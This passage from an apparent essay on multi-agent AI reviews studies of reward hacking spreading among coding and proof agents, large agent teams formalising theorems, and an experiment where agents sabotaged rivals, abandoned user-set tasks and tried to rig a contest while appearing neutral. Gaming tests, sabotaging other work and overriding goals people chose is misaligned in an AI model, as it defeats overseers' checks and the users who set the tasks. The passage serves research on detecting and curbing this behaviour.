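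Copies can also overload whatever they share. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity. They all wrote programs that requested access up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

One advantage of redundancy is that a group of copies can lose any one member without losing an ability. Agents that run on one model can also become different if they have different tasks, information or roles, but someone or something has to keep them different.

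### How cheating spreads

The most detailed evidence on free riding among AI agents comes from 17 preregistered experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent had to write a program that was then run through several tests, one of which was faulty. Suppose the program should double a number, but a test expects 9 when the input is 4. A correct program gives 8 and fails that test. Agents were told to report any task they could not complete as specified, and were forbidden to write special code just to pass a test. An agent that made its program return 9 for that input was cheating.

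Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

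After the first round, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

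Rejecting the cheats only partly stopped agents from copying them. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% of agents still copied it, compared with 96% without the note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even the rejected cheats showed agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated.

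Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest. On one programming problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

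This is a problem for Heylighen and Campbell's argument that conformist pressure restrains free riders. If agents copied the majority, one cheat among six neighbours would have little effect. These agents seem to have copied what worked, since they could run the tests themselves and every honest program failed. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though these agents had not seen anyone cheat. A shared record can therefore coordinate agents, as stigmergy requires, while spreading a method that defeats the purpose of the work.

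Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks where planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. The timing of a warning also mattered. After the same warning in a team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it. In teams with an unlabelled record and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

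The effect also has limits. On the other programming problem in the network experiment, every agent followed the rule despite the planted cheater. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on little of the habit.

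The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, and about 80% of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The study is strong evidence that cheating can spread in this way, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Cheating has also spread without a planted cheater. The news site tbreak describes a study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. After the group had genuinely solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader and shared it in the group's library. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints. They had no way to stop the cheating, unlike honeybee workers, which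 can destroy an egg that another worker has laid.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether cheating spreads between agents or whether they share a tendency to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents seem to have picked up unwanted behaviour from a message board. It adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

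### A thousand agents and one proof

Large groups of agents have also finished long projects. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995. Dozens of agents wrote out every step in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

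The first attempts failed because, according to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, helped build (DAPLab, 2026). It maps how all the statements depend on one another, so an agent can see which still need a proof. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

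*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer it. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long.

The coordination is impressive, but people had already done some of the organising. They chose the theorem and appointed the lead. They also supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved results from the first run. The agents also ran on a newer model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the agents' own organisation.

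Axiom Math, an AI company, took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians had needed some 15,000 pages to prove that the list of these groups was complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the initial plan they gave the agents. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, says the work was split into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

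The project found 34 significant places where the published proof needed correction. The most serious was a gap in an argument from 1986, which Axiom repaired with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. The original proof was the work of a large human collective with nobody in charge, much like the science that Heylighen offers as a model for the global brain. Its main result was right, but the gap remained in the published argument for 40 years.

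The groups differed less in whether the agents cooperated than in who set the goal and what checked the work.

| Group | Who set the goal | What the agents used to coordinate | What decided whether work was acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat proof, first run | Anthropic's researcher | A map of statements and occasional instructions | Lean |
| Fermat proof, second run | Anthropic's researchers | A lead agent and a shared database | Lean and an automatic grader |
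| Finite simple groups | Axiom's staff | A plan and human direction | Lean |
| Search for security flaws | Anthropic's researchers | A shared forum | Other agents and an arbiter agent |
| Vaid's teams | Vaid | A record of teammates' code | Tests, one of them faulty |

The proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a missing step, so agents gain nothing by copying an invalid step, however many of them do it. The agents in Vaid's teams had an incentive to cheat, because the check rejected every honest program. Paglieri's group found that even mathematical proofs can't be trusted if the grader has a flaw. With a reliable check, a group can finish a long project even if none of its members cares about honesty, but the check must be independent of the group's own opinion of its work.

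### Tool, crowd or higher-level system

A group can be large and successful without being a higher-level system. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's theorem are better described as a coordinated tool. They had a hierarchy, but people set their goal and could stop them, and an external program checked the result. The lead agent controlled the helpers in Turchin's sense, with people above it.

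Vaid's networks behaved more like a crowd. Each agent reacted to its neighbours, which produced a pattern no one had planned, but the network did nothing to keep cheating at any particular level. Joslyn's conditions suggest how an experimenter could test for group control. Researchers could repeatedly introduce a cheat. If the agents themselves brought cheating back down each time, by detecting it and limiting what cheats could do, the group would control its members' honesty. Warnings in Vaid's experiments came close to this, but Vaid had planted the agents that gave them and scripted when they did so.

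In another Anthropic experiment, the agents came closer to acting as a group that makes and enforces its own rule. Researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon began to sabotage each other, for example by locking accounts and running programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work. Some groups never settled the conflict, and in others one agent won by force. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

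In several of those runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version performed best. The losing agents then gave up the tasks their users had set. The contest was briefly a controller in Turchin's sense, since its results represented the agents' work and limited what each agent did next. Unlike any of the large proof projects, it also overrode goals that people had chosen.

The contest was fragile, however, because the agents were three copies of one model, and one of them tried to choose measures that would favour its own language while appearing neutral. In a stronger test, researchers would give the losers a chance to break the agreement in secret and check whether the others could detect and stop them. They could then replace the agents one at a time and check whether the newcomers followed the rule.
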